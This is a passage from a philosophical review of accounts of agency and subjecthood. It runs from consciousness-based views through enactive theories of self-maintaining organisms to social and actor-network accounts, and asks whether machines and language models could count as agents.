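Mitchell and Jennings hold that to be conscious is to be an experiencing subject. According to Closer To Truth's *Mitchell and Jennings's Consciousness Needs a Subject*, a summary that Mitchell verified, they think that a person who sees red experiences being herself, seeing red. This self lasts through time and includes her memories, habits and projects. They describe a subject as a living being with interests, and hold that such beings precede consciousness both evolutionarily and conceptually.

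This reverses the order in Brizio and Tirassa, who hold that there is no subjectivity without consciousness. If subjects with interests came first, some organisms must have had interests before they had any experience. They would be subjects in a weaker sense, and someone who wanted to separate agency from experience could argue that they were already acting.

The link to biology is also looser than the phrase "living being" suggests. Mitchell and Jennings define the conscious way of being by relations between the subject and the world, between levels of processing within the subject, and between its past and future selves. They conclude that artificial systems might well have these relations. If so, either life is unnecessary for being a subject, or a machine with the right relations would have interests in whatever sense matters. Kleiner similarly objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism*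 that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

Someone who doubts that relations are enough can return to Nagel's robot and imagine a machine that has all the relations but experiences nothing. Mitchell and Jennings would presumably deny that such a machine is possible, but they need an argument for this. Their position is closer to the interactive view than Fuchs's is, because they think a relation to the world is part of what makes a conscious subject.

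### No agreed test

These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody can observe another being's experience. Researchers can measure behaviour, metabolism or brain rhythms, but treating any of these as a sign of experience requires a further premise. To check a proposed test, they would need cases in which they already knew whether experience was present. Reports of experience help when they come from people, but a language model trained on human writing can produce similar reports whether or not it feels anything.

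Supporters of the account can therefore agree on what a subject is but disagree about which things are subjects. Mitchell and Jennings would regard a machine that had every relation on their list as a serious candidate, but Fuchs would reject it because it would not be alive. No available measurement would show who was right. This is a considerable disadvantage for anyone deciding how to treat a particular machine, although whether the machine's moral standing depends on experience is a separate question.

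Defenders of the account reply that the lack of a test does not change the facts. Nobody will ever find out whether a particular dinosaur was in pain when it died, but it may have been. Brizio and Tirassa similarly admit that they have no idea how a few kilograms of matter can be subjective, but say that this "does not make it less real". In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) accept that behavioural, functional and neural signs are essential tools for studying consciousness. But they think it is a mistake to assume that science should account only for such objective properties, because it also has to explain what experience is like for the one who has it.

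## The enactive account: agents form by acting on their surroundings

The enactive account holds that an agent is a system that has to keep acting on its surroundings to go on existing, and that its surroundings matter to it for that reason. The account starts from activity that biologists can measure, such as how a bacterium takes in sugar, repairs itself and changes direction as it swims. Nobody can observe whether the bacterium feels anything. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the name in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and later writers have developed the account in different directions.

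### From a candle flame to a bacterium

Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, contrasts things that last without doing anything, such as an atom that stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough to break it up, with processes that stop if nothing keeps them going. His standard example of such a process is a candle flame, which helps to maintain the conditions it depends on. Its heat vaporises the wax and sets up a current that brings in fresh oxygen, and both keep the flame hot enough to burn. Under an upturned glass, the flame soon goes out because fresh oxygen can't reach it.

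Some conditions help such a process continue and others do not. Bickhard takes this difference to be the origin of norms, in a very minimal sense. Drawing in oxygen serves a function for the flame because the flame would go out without it, whereas an isolated atom needs no such input to persist.

A candle flame has no other process to switch to when the wax runs out, but a bacterium can change what it does when conditions get worse. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it is rising, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself as conditions change. On the enactive account, agency begins with this sort of regulation.

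The second step is the most disputable. A flame needs oxygen, but it doesn't obviously follow that oxygen is *good* for the flame. As Barandiaran (2008) points out, words such as "good" and "bad" or "adaptive" and "maladaptive" bring an asymmetry of value into descriptions of the world, which is a problem for approaches that rely on physics alone. Bickhard accuses enactivists of avoiding this problem by calling life "precarious", which he considers an evaluation already, without explaining where the evaluation comes from. But a critic could raise the same objection to Bickhard, since a flame going out may be just another physical change unless it matters to someone.

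The norm is most plausibly meant to be minimal, requiring only that a system can do better or worse by a standard that no designer or onlooker has set for it. Nobody in this debate claims that a flame cares what happens to it. Meeting this requirement may be enough for a basic kind of agency, but it is much less than what would normally count as having interests.

### Two systems that change each other

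Bickhard's first model of interaction, from 1973, connected two abstract machines so that each machine's output was the other's input. He treated one as the system and the other as its environment. Each machine has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and that state and its input together determine its next state.

Suppose one machine is a simple robot and the other is a door that can be locked, closed or open. The door's output is "blocked" if it is locked or closed and "clear" if it is open. A push opens a closed door but has no effect on a locked one. The robot pushes once. It ends in one state if its inputs were "blocked" and then "clear", and in a different state if they were "blocked" both times. Before the push, a locked door and a closed door give the robot the same input, so it can tell them apart only by acting on them.

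When a robot opens an unlocked door, it also detects that the door was unlocked, and Bickhard argues that both descriptions fit the same interaction. He later replaced the abstract machines in his account with dynamical systems, which change continuously, because abstract machine theory could not capture timing.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), use a continuous model of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, it begins with two equations:

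dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the conditions under which they affect each other, such as how firm the ground is. The first equation gives how fast the system changes, which depends on its own state and on the environment. The second does the same for the environment.

The system and the environment play the same role in the equations, so swapping their labels gives an equally good model. The door, for example, changes the robot's state as much as the robot changes the door's. The earth and the moon are also coupled, and neither is an agent. Coupling therefore cannot be enough for agency, so Barandiaran and colleagues looked for what else an agent needs.

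### Three conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues found that many existing definitions of agency assume what they are supposed to explain. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for instance, says that an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting upon it. But someone who doesn't know whether a thing is an agent probably doesn't know whether it perceives or acts either. Barandiaran and colleagues instead propose three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

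The first is individuality. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, rather than depend on an observer to do so. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only for the person who works there, since nothing about the objects themselves separates them from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer in this way, because the observer would also need an identity, which a second observer would have to confer, and so on without end.

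This argument doesn't exclude robots, because the regress stops as soon as one observer has an identity of its own, and that observer could then confer identities on robots. To exclude them, Barandiaran and colleagues need the stronger claim that a conferred identity is never enough for agency. They find support in the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that an organism has an identity of its own, while an artefact gets its identity from the people who recognise it.

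The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two simple ways to define this. The first is that the agent supplies the energy. A gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind and steers with small movements of its wings, yet gliding still seems to be something the bird does. The second is to measure which side has more influence on the other. Gravity and air control the movement of a person who dives from a cliff for nearly the whole descent, just as they do for a person who falls. The two cases would be hard to distinguish statistically without a large number of nearly identical descents.

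What the diver did was to change the terms of the exchange. By moving her legs she went from standing on solid ground to falling freely. Barandiaran and colleagues add a third equation for this:

Δp = H(S), during an interval T

Here p is some of the conditions in Q, and the equation describes how they change depending on the state of the system. The equation holds only for a while, since the diver doesn't have to keep jumping as she falls. It also depends on the remaining conditions in Q, because the same movement in the middle of a field would have been a hop instead of a dive.

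They admit a weakness in this proposal. The modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition of the exchange or as one more variable within it. If so, two modellers could describe the same events correctly and disagree about which side was modulating the exchange.

The third condition is normativity, which means that an agent's regulation can succeed or fail by the agent's own norms. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from a well-defined individual and from her own muscles, but she isn't doing anything by trembling, because the movements don't succeed or fail by any norm of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that many norms come from other people, but they hold that an individual still has to adopt a norm and be affected by meeting it or falling short.

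A system can meet two of the conditions and still not act. A kitten is an individual, and its own body sets the temperature it needs, but when a cat pulls the kitten close to warm it, the cat rather than the kitten is regulating the exchange of heat.

### Swimming towards sugar

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is the clearest case that meets all three conditions. Its metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that produces the cell's components, including the membrane around them. The membrane keeps the chemicals concentrated enough to go on reacting. Each process in the network depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to stop if removed from the network. This mutual dependence makes the bacterium an individual and determines what belongs to it. Although the bacterium needs the sugar in the water, the sugar is not part of it because the sugar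 does not depend on the bacterium.

The bacterium moves by rotating its flagella, the long filaments attached to its surface. Receptors in its membrane respond to sugar, and the rotation changes depending on whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling. By changing the rotation, the bacterium changes what water it enters next, which gives it the required asymmetry. A bacterium drifting in a current would also enter different water, but it would not be the source of the change.

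Normativity comes from the metabolism. Without sugar the network eventually fails, so swimming towards more sugar is right for the bacterium and swimming towards less is wrong. A biologist can discover this but doesn't decide it. The word "towards", however, describes the movement from an observer's point of view. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the bacterium has no access to its own movements through space. It encounters only a series of stronger and weaker concentrations, and only an observer can see the gradient.

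Barandiaran and colleagues chose a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. If the swimming mechanism worked independently, it might carry the cell towards sugar whether or not the cell needed any. The behaviour would then be useful without being a response to the cell's own norms. Reflexes in animals raise the same doubt, and the status of such behaviour remains open.

The other difficulty is that if survival is the only norm, death seems to be the only failure. Yet a bacterium that briefly swims the wrong way and then turns round has surely made a mistake and corrected it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) addresses this by looking for a graded measure of viability, so that a system can fail and recover. It models a minimal metabolism coupled to a gradient-climbing mechanism to study how the processes that establish a norm relate to those that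 follow it.

### Sensorimotor subjectivity

So far, the bacterium is a subject only in that it is a source of action. Thompson, in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005), argues that it also has a perspective. Sucrose molecules would be in the water even if nothing lived there, but they are food only in relation to an organism that can live on them. In this sense, the bacterium's way of life determines what its surroundings mean to it.

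An animal with a nervous system has a richer perspective of the same kind. Its nervous system links sensing and movement so that each depends on the other, and integrates the body so that it moves as a unit. Thompson calls the resulting kind of subjecthood sensorimotor. His main example is a person reaching for a cup of tea. She locates the cup by its relation to her hand and grasps it in a way that suits drinking, without first working out its position in the room.

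Thompson contrasts the bacterium with a missile guidance system. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë had written that such a system has mastery of how its input changes as it tracks an aeroplane. Thompson objects that only an observer would credit it with mastery. The missile moves and senses in a loop, as the bacterium does, but the loop does nothing to produce or sustain the missile. Even a missile that tracked perfectly would therefore have no perspective.

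None of this explains what experience is like, and Thompson does not claim that it does. O'Regan, Noë and Erik Myin had tried to explain the felt character of perception through two features. When someone looks at a book on her desk, the slightest movement of her head changes what reaches her eyes, and any sudden movement of the book catches her attention. Neither is true of a book in the next room, which she can only think about. This would explain why the book on her desk seems present to her and the book in the next room does not.

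Thompson accepts this, but he thinks it shows only how the book is available to her, not why she experiences seeing it as her own. To explain that, he turns to the self-awareness that phenomenologists describe as coming before reflection, and he locates it in the body. When a person's right hand touches her left, she at first feels the left hand as an object. But the left hand can also begin to feel the right. A theory of experience would have to explain how a body can be both the object felt and the one feeling it.

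Thompson's account gives a reason to say that a bacterium has a perspective, in the sense that some things are food for it and others are not, but no reason to say that things appear to it in any way. Thompson says that more work is needed here. Someone who holds the consciousness-based account could therefore accept everything he writes about sugar and still deny that the bacterium is a subject.

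### Encounters that nobody controls

Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for how an agent gives meaning to its surroundings. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, illustrate it with the softness of a sponge. A person discovers the softness by squeezing, so it depends on her hands as well as on the sponge. For an ant, the same sponge is solid ground. They then ask what happens when one sense-maker meets another.

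Part of their answer is that people synchronise very easily. In an experiment by Schmidt and O'Brien, pairs of people each swung a pendulum and tried not to synchronise. They succeeded when they could not see each other, but when they could, their swings strongly tended to synchronise. Pendulum clocks hanging near each other on a wall can synchronise too, so coordination needn't involve any special social skill.

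Coordination can also keep an encounter going against the wishes of the people in it. For example, two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, which leaves them face to face again with few other moves available. Each matching sidestep preserves the symmetry between them, which makes another more likely. Their efforts to end the encounter keep it going until one of them stops and waves the other through.

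De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that an interaction can become autonomous for a short time, in much the same sense as a cell. They call it social only if the people involved regulate the exchange itself and each remains autonomous. Strangers who merely warm each other at a crowded bus stop fail the first condition, and a dance fails the second if one partner goes completely limp and has to be carried around the floor.

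Such an encounter can shape what people mean as well as how they move. In a recorded conversation over a video link with a delay, one speaker praised a presentation and heard nothing back. She then added that it was good if one liked that kind of work. The other speaker, who may have agreed with the original praise, gave a lukewarm reply. Partly because of the delay, they ended up with a less favourable judgement than either might have reached alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call the general phenomenon participatory sense-making. In its fullest form, people together create a meaning that neither had beforehand, as when a gesture in charades becomes a private joke between friends. They also cite experiments on perceptual crossing, in which pairs of people find each other by touch in a simple virtual space.

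They claim that the interaction in the corridor can't be reduced to individual actions or intentions. This is convincing for intentions, since neither person intends to keep meeting the other, but less so for actions. Someone who knew the corridor's width and how quickly each person reacts might predict the whole episode without mentioning an autonomous interaction, much as a physicist can predict what two clocks on a wall will do.

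It is also doubtful that the encounter is itself an agent. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, it would have to regulate its exchange with its surroundings in a way that helped it last, but the dance in the corridor seems to last only because the walls are close together. Participatory sense-making also cannot explain how agents first arise, because its definition requires at least two of them from the start. Like the carriers with their table, the people in the corridor were agents before they met. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that the two become *interactors* only in the interaction, but this is a role taken on by people who are already agents.

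### Whether self-maintenance puts agency back inside

The account of the bacterium may look like another internal account, with metabolism in place of beliefs or experience. Barandiaran and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that all three conditions depend on the agent's inner organisation, and that we must "look inside" to explain them. They think judging a system by its behaviour alone is much less secure.

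Bickhard shares many of the enactivists' aims but makes a related complaint. De Jaegher and Di Paolo define an autonomous system as a network of processes in which each process depends on others in the network, and they add that outside conditions may also be necessary. Bickhard finds this much too weak. In his view, a living system is the activity of maintaining its relation to the conditions it lives on, so its need for an environment is part of what it is.

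This is also the best reply to the objection. The reactions inside a bacterium use sugar from the water and release waste into it, and the bacterium persists as an individual only while this exchange continues. If the exchange stopped for good, the result would be a dead cell rather than an idle agent. The intentional account seems to allow for an agent who has all her beliefs and plans while interacting with nothing, but the enactive account does not. Even a castaway asleep on her raft is interacting with her surroundings by breathing and keeping warm.

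The reply works against the idea of an agent that is complete before it acts. But the interaction it relies on can be as basic as taking in air and food, with nobody else present. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent, once formed, does not need a community to give it its identity, although they accept that it may have needed one to develop. So on the enactive account, exchange with the environment is essential to basic agency, while other people are at most a cause of it.

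Dormant organisms are a difficult case for the enactive account. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then grow again when conditions improve. An enactivist can say that a dormant spore is not an agent but can become one. That seems reasonable, but it means that something inside the spore preserves the capacity for agency while exchange with its surroundings has almost stopped. A defender of internal accounts would say that this internal feature is what matters for agency.

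Bickhard's view avoids some of these problems because he doesn't think that living things always form definite individuals. Crabgrass spreads across a field by runners, some alive, some dead and some decaying, and there may be no fact about how many plants there are. If he is right, self-maintenance does not always produce the clear boundary that the first of the three conditions requires. He can then say that there was never a sealed interior to contain agency. But he gives up some of the precision that made the bacterium a good example.

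### Artefacts that do not maintain themselves

On this account, most machines do not act. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone set it to 20. If it fails, the room gets cold and the people in it are uncomfortable, but the thermostat is no worse off by any standard of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. They apply this to systems that maximise a function that a designer has fixed in advance.

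A robotic lawnmower that returns to its charging station is a harder case because it seems to look after itself. It will stop if it doesn't reach the station, but its motor and casing stay intact without a charge, so it can spend the winter in a shed and still work in the spring. A bacterium that runs out of food, by contrast, starts to break down. In Bickhard's terms, the lawnmower's body lasts in the way an atom does, and only its movement has to be kept going. A language model resembles the lawnmower in this respect because its stored parameters stay the same when nobody is using it.

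The same reasoning limits what people can do together with such machines. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* draws on participatory sense-making to describe people who draw with AI programs such as the Drawing Apprentice. The original definition of participatory sense-making requires both partners to be autonomous. If the program does not maintain itself in any way, the person is using an unusually responsive tool and does the sense-making herself, though the drawings may well differ from anything she would have made alone.

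Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or habits. A habit such as taking a certain route to work lasts partly because a person keeps taking it, and it may support other habits, such as buying coffee on the way. A robot with a network of habits that would fade unless it kept acting on them might have something of its own to lose, even with a steel body. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, this possibility was almost unexplored in 2009, when models usually covered either how a system builds itself or how it behaves, but seldom both.

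This makes it easier for machines to qualify as agents, but it also makes the account harder to apply. It is much less clear when a network of habits has ceased to exist, or has changed enough to count as a different network, than when a cell has died. A designer could also deliberately give a robot habits that decay, and critics would ask whether the resulting norms belonged to the robot or to the designer. Barandiaran and colleagues might answer that bacteria didn't choose their metabolism either, so it doesn't matter who started the process as long as the robot's own activity now sustains it.

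## The social account: agency is produced and ascribed between people and things

On the enactive account, an agent needs air and food but does not need other agents. Social accounts give other people, and sometimes things, a much larger role in agency. Many of these accounts were partly influenced by the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose lectures were published after his death as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934).

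Mead compared people with fighting dogs. When one dog gets ready to spring, the other shifts its stance, and the first changes its attack in response. Mead thought that neither dog can see its own movements as the other does, but that people can see theirs this way, largely because they hear themselves speak. Someone who asks a friend to fetch a chair for a visitor also hears the request and feels some of the same pull to get it. If the friend is slow, the speaker may get the chair herself. Mead called this taking the attitude of the other. Children practise it when they play at being a shopkeeper and then a customer. Baseball demands more, since each player has to know what everyone else on the field is ready to do. A child who can play it has learned to look at her own conduct from the standpoint of the whole team. For Mead, having a self means being able to look at oneself from the standpoint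 of a community.

A self of this kind has more to do with being a source of action than with having a felt point of view. Someone who can anticipate how others will take her action can hold back or do something else. A baby with earache is in pain long before it can see itself as others do, so a felt point of view doesn't require this kind of self.

Mead thought that a self could not arise outside society, but that once formed, it could exist alone because it could converse with itself in thought. A castaway, for example, could still talk things over with herself in the language other people taught her. Mead's claim is therefore mainly causal, and a defender of the intentional account could accept it.

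Mead also extended the idea to things. He said that an engineer building a bridge is talking to nature, because the stresses in the structure respond to what the engineer does. Mead presumably did not think that steel has a self, but later writers have treated things as participants in action much more literally. They have often failed to distinguish two claims. The *effect claim* is that agency is an effect of arrangements of people and things. The *status claim*, which Tulchinskii made about children, is that agency is a status that others grant.

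Something can have an effect without having social standing, and it can have standing before it has any effect. A patch of ice can send a car off the road although nobody has granted it any standing, and a newly registered company can have legal standing before it has done anything. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) calls any vector of change an agent, including a chemical agent, but calls something a moral agent only if a society considers it responsible for its actions.

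### Agency as an effect

The best-known version of the effect claim comes from actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour and others developed from the 1980s. They describe an event by following everything that took part in it, human or not. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour counted anything that changes a state of affairs as an actor. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, quote his complaint that if action is limited to what humans intend, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a cat could act. In one of Latour's examples, hotel guests forget to hand in their keys however politely the manager asks, so the manager attaches a heavy weight to each key. Guests then return the keys to get rid of the weight, which makes the weight an actor by Latour's definition.

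Latour's most famous example is the gun. He rejected both the slogan "guns kill people" and the gun lobby's reply, "people kill people", because the first treats the gun as controlling its owner and the second treats it as a neutral tool. An angry man who wants only to hurt someone may come to want to kill once he has a gun in his hand. Both the man and the gun are different when he is holding it. Latour concluded that the actor is the man and the gun together, and that everything that took part in the act shares responsibility for it.

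The example makes a good case that the gun affects what the man wants as well as what he can do, but a weaker case for treating the man and the gun alike. Even without the gun, the man would be angry and want to hurt someone, whereas the gun would do nothing by itself. A defender of the intentional account can say that the gun changed the man's intentions and that he then acted on them.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use machines, distinguishes more carefully between the two. In the research behind *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she recorded people working in pairs on a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect a few things, such as the opening of a cover, but not what the users said to each other or what puzzled them. The users still read each new message as a reply to whatever they had just done, and this was the main reason the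 machine seemed to be taking part in a conversation.

Suchman and Jutta Weber later applied this approach to autonomous weapons. As Timaite and Castelle report, they proposed treating agency and autonomy as effects of "discourses and material practices" rather than as attributes inherent in entities. Some of these practices join humans and machines, and others mark the differences between them. For a weapon that selects its own targets, this would mean examining how engineers, officers and official documents come to describe the selection as the weapon's own. Suchman does not accept every such description. *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* (Schrape, 2025) quotes her view that social scientists should challenge ways of talking that "mystify" the agency of AI.

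Karen Barad, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, makes the most radical version of the effect claim. Latour's man and gun both exist before he picks it up, but Barad holds that the parties to an interaction do not exist beforehand as separate agents, and uses "intra-action" instead of "interaction" to avoid implying that they do. The idea comes from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics. Bohr argued that a particle has a definite position only in an experiment set up to measure position, and that such a setup rules out measuring momentum at the same time. Barad takes this to show that the boundary between what is measured and what measures it comes from the whole arrangement, and extends the point to people and their surroundings, so that agency is something that happens rather than something anyone possesses.

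Extending Barad's claim from particles to people is a large step. The two carriers in the doorway had names, weights and opinions before they picked up the table. Barad could answer that earlier intra-actions had already formed them, since the claim is only that things have definite boundaries only within some arrangement. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a particular encounter, such as carrying the table, produces the parties to it, which is what most people would want to know.

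Striano's *Can Artificial Agents Act?* raises another problem. An assembly line sets workers' pace and even shapes their posture, but if agency belongs only to the whole arrangement, it is hard to say that the line is doing this to them, or to decide which part to change. Striano fears a kind of fatalism in which nobody can control what technology does. He keeps intra-action as a description of the whole system but adds ordinary interaction between parts that have their own causal powers. This seems a sensible correction, though it gives up the most distinctive part of Barad's view.

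### Action in degrees

In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask who flies the tourists to Tenerife. The pilot does, but so does the airline or the tour operator, and during the landing the autopilot may be flying the plane. They think all these answers are partly right, because flying the tourists consists of many activities, from steering the plane to selling tickets and maintaining engines. Naming the pilot as the one who acts means picking one participant out of a stream of activity, and how far such choices are up to the observer is a further question. After a crash, investigators and courts make these choices in detail, using the flight recorder to work out what the pilot, the software, the engines, the ground crew and air traffic control each contributed, and assigning responsibility accordingly.

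Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer sort contributions to action into three levels, which they adapt from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. At the lowest level, acting means causing a change. A bank clerk and a cash machine both count out notes and hand them over, and customers seldom care which does it.

At the middle level, acting requires being able to do otherwise. If a customer suddenly wants less money and only small notes, a clerk can adjust, while a simple cash machine carries on with its program. Other machines adjust better. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mention the shooting game Counter-Strike, whose players could already find it hard to tell whether their opponents were people or programs.

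The highest level involves words such as "believe", "want" and "intend". Behaviour reaches this level if someone interprets it in these words, or if the system uses such concepts to control it. People can interpret a chess program as if it wanted to win. Programmers build these concepts into the software of a BDI ("belief, desire, intention") agent. The program keeps a goal until it has achieved it or found it unachievable, and keeps a commitment until it has fulfilled it or the other party has released it.

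Each level also has degrees. At the middle level, an official who picks one of the few options the rules allow has less freedom than someone who thinks up her own, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer apply the same scale to software. They add that the level that matters depends on the situation. If people judge the clerk only by whether the money arrives, they have no reason to hold the machine to a higher standard.

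The highest level is the weak point because its definition combines how people talk about a thing with how the thing works. The chess program qualifies on the first ground and the BDI agent on the second. Anyone could discover how a program works by reading its code, so on the second ground the scheme comes close to the intentional account. The words in the code can't be what matters, since a programmer could rename every "goal" and the program would behave exactly as before. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer partly allow for the combination of grounds by ranking cases according to how far the ability to act intentionally depends on what others ascribe. At one extreme they put the trial, where a finding about what the accused intended may reveal more about the court's agency than about the accused's.

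### Whether the word still excludes anything

One objection to the effect claim is that everything makes a difference to something. If making a difference is enough to count as acting, the dust that made the man blink acted just as much as the friend who winked at him. People use the word "agent" to distinguish what someone does from what merely happens, and under Latour's definition the word no longer makes that distinction.

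Latour's partial answer was to ask whether a thing makes a difference to the course of another agent's action, and whether anyone can devise a trial that detects the difference. A weight on a hotel key fails this test if guests would have returned the key anyway. So the definition can exclude a thing on a given occasion, but it excludes nothing permanently. It still doesn't separate the friend from the dust, though Latour probably wouldn't have minded, because he wanted researchers to stop deciding in advance who or what could take part in an action.

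This is often sound advice about research, although it doesn't explain what an agent is. Someone investigating a plane crash shouldn't rule out the software just because software can't intend anything. *Reassembling Agency*, a study of AI in scientific work, uses the approach this way, turning agency into a verb, "agencing", to describe how laboratories organise the room for action and judgement. It concludes that AI continues patterns that go back to the start of statistics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Puzio, in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, also uses actor-network theory to draw attention to the material side of language models, which she thinks the debate about their agency has largely overlooked.

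In *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, Schreiber (2024) defines agency by its effects but denies that it is mere causality, because an agent has to be the author of an effect, meaning both its cause and its occasion. He adds that an author need not be a person. It is hard to see what this definition rules out. If a flood can be the author of the damage it does, authorship adds nothing to causality. Otherwise, Schreiber has to say what an AI system has that a flood lacks, and the most likely candidates, such as adapting to new circumstances, come from other accounts of agency.

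Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer have a better reply. They keep Latour's sense of acting as their lowest level but object that actor-network theory cannot distinguish a key weight from even the simplest software that reacts to its surroundings. Their middle level distinguishes the two by what the software can do, an ability it keeps when nobody is using it. Most of what makes their scheme informative therefore comes from the two higher levels, and very little from the effect claim.

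### Agency as a licence

Supporters of the status claim avoid this objection because a status can't belong to everything. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, describe agency as "a socially granted license to issue actions". Entities acquire this licence in social practices, and other people monitor how they use it. The paper's matrix sorts agents by the abilities that others attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks. Not everyone can grant the licence. For example, a child may treat her doll as an agent, but that doesn't make the doll an agent in dealings with a bank.

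On this approach, sociologists should study when people start to treat something as an agent, instead of asking what agency really is. Anicker and Flaßhoff did this in an experiment with ChatGPT. According to Timaite and Castelle, some participants attributed the qualities of an agent to the chatbot in a questionnaire afterwards, and others did not. The difference was probably due at least partly to the participants themselves, or to how their conversations had gone.

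Legal history also supports this account. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, who accept the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's thesis that attribution makes something an action, point out that the law has often changed who or what counts as an agent. From the late Middle Ages, jurists extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. Until the 1970s, German criminal law did not recognise that a mental illness without a physical cause could remove a person's guilt. A person with the same illness might therefore have been guilty under the old law but not under the new one.

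These cases show that lawmakers can change who counts as responsible, but not that the reform changed what anyone was able to do. The reformers presumably thought that some people with these illnesses had never had full control over their actions and that the law had wrongly treated them as if they did.

### The case against "increasing agency"

Timaite and Castelle use the status claim to criticise AI research. They see agency as a status that people assign in social interactions, not a property that an individual has, and assigning it always involves accountability. The same system may count as an agent for one observer but not another, or in one legal setting but not another.

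To find out what AI researchers mean by the word, they searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited publications. They followed the citations in both directions and picked a few definitions they considered exemplary. They scored six of these, from 1993 to 1997, on a grid that draws on the work of the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Part of the grid concerns flexibility, which means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Another part concerns accountability, which means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights and duties. A driver normally has both. She steers, plans her route and watches for other cars, and she has to explain herself after a collision. In a self-driving car, the machine steers, and people disagree about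 who should explain a collision.

All six definitions included control and design. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation or any element of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another agent's action may owe that agent a favour.

Timaite and Castelle chose their small sample by hand, but the pattern is probably real, since few computer scientists of the 1990s had reason to think about blame. It is less clear what the pattern proves. They took the grid from a theory in which accountability is part of agency, so the empty cells show that AI researchers were using a different concept, not a wrong one. The grid also leaves out some relations. The roboticist Tim Smithers, inspired by Varela, wrote that being an agent is "a result of an ongoing interaction", but Timaite and Castelle still class his definition as an individual one, apparently because he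 meant interaction with an environment rather than with a society.

Timaite and Castelle draw their evidence that agency is social largely from linguistic anthropology. In some languages, speakers must mark the subject of "the boy threw the rock" differently from the subject of "the boy fell". Alessandro Duranti studied this in Samoan, where the marking can show whom a speaker regards as an agent. English speakers can more easily leave this unstated, for instance by saying "the rock was thrown". Laura Ahearn, whose work Timaite and Castelle follow closely, recommends studying how people talk about their own and others' actions and how they attribute responsibility for events.

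Grammar of this kind is good evidence of what people believe. But Turkish speakers mark whether they witnessed an event or only heard about it, and the form they choose doesn't determine whether they witnessed it. A speaker who uses the witnessed form to describe a fight she never saw has said something misleading. In the same way, a Samoan speaker could identify the wrong person as the one who threw the rock.

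Timaite and Castelle also argue that it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". Ahearn wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity, and that talking of having more or less of it is not useful. One of the main papers they criticize is *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), in which Alan Chan and colleagues list characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, such as pursuing goals, planning over long periods and affecting the world without a human in between. Timaite and Castelle think the increase is in how often people ascribe agency to such systems.

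This goes further than their own theory requires. Control, planning and anticipation, which they group under flexibility, all come in degrees. A program that can plan fifty steps ahead is more flexible than one that can plan two, whatever anyone thinks of it. A status can have degrees too. A learner may drive only with a supervisor, and a fourteen-year-old may make some contracts but not others. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also treat attribution as constitutive, yet they speak of degrees of agency. Timaite and Castelle can fairly say that none of this amounts to accountability. A program that worked unsupervised for weeks would still not be an agent in their sense if nobody could hold it answerable for the result.

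### How an attribution could be mistaken

If people make something an agent by treating it as one, it is unclear how they could ever be wrong. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned them into questions, so a user who mentioned a problem with her mother might be asked to say more about her family. Schrape recounts that some users began to attribute emotions to the program. This disturbed Weizenbaum because he knew how simple its rules were, and he clearly thought these users were mistaken. A similar mistake about agency should be possible. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer observe that people once attributed the full capacity to act to gods rather than human beings. A simple version of the status claim implies that these gods really were agents for as long as people treated them as agents.

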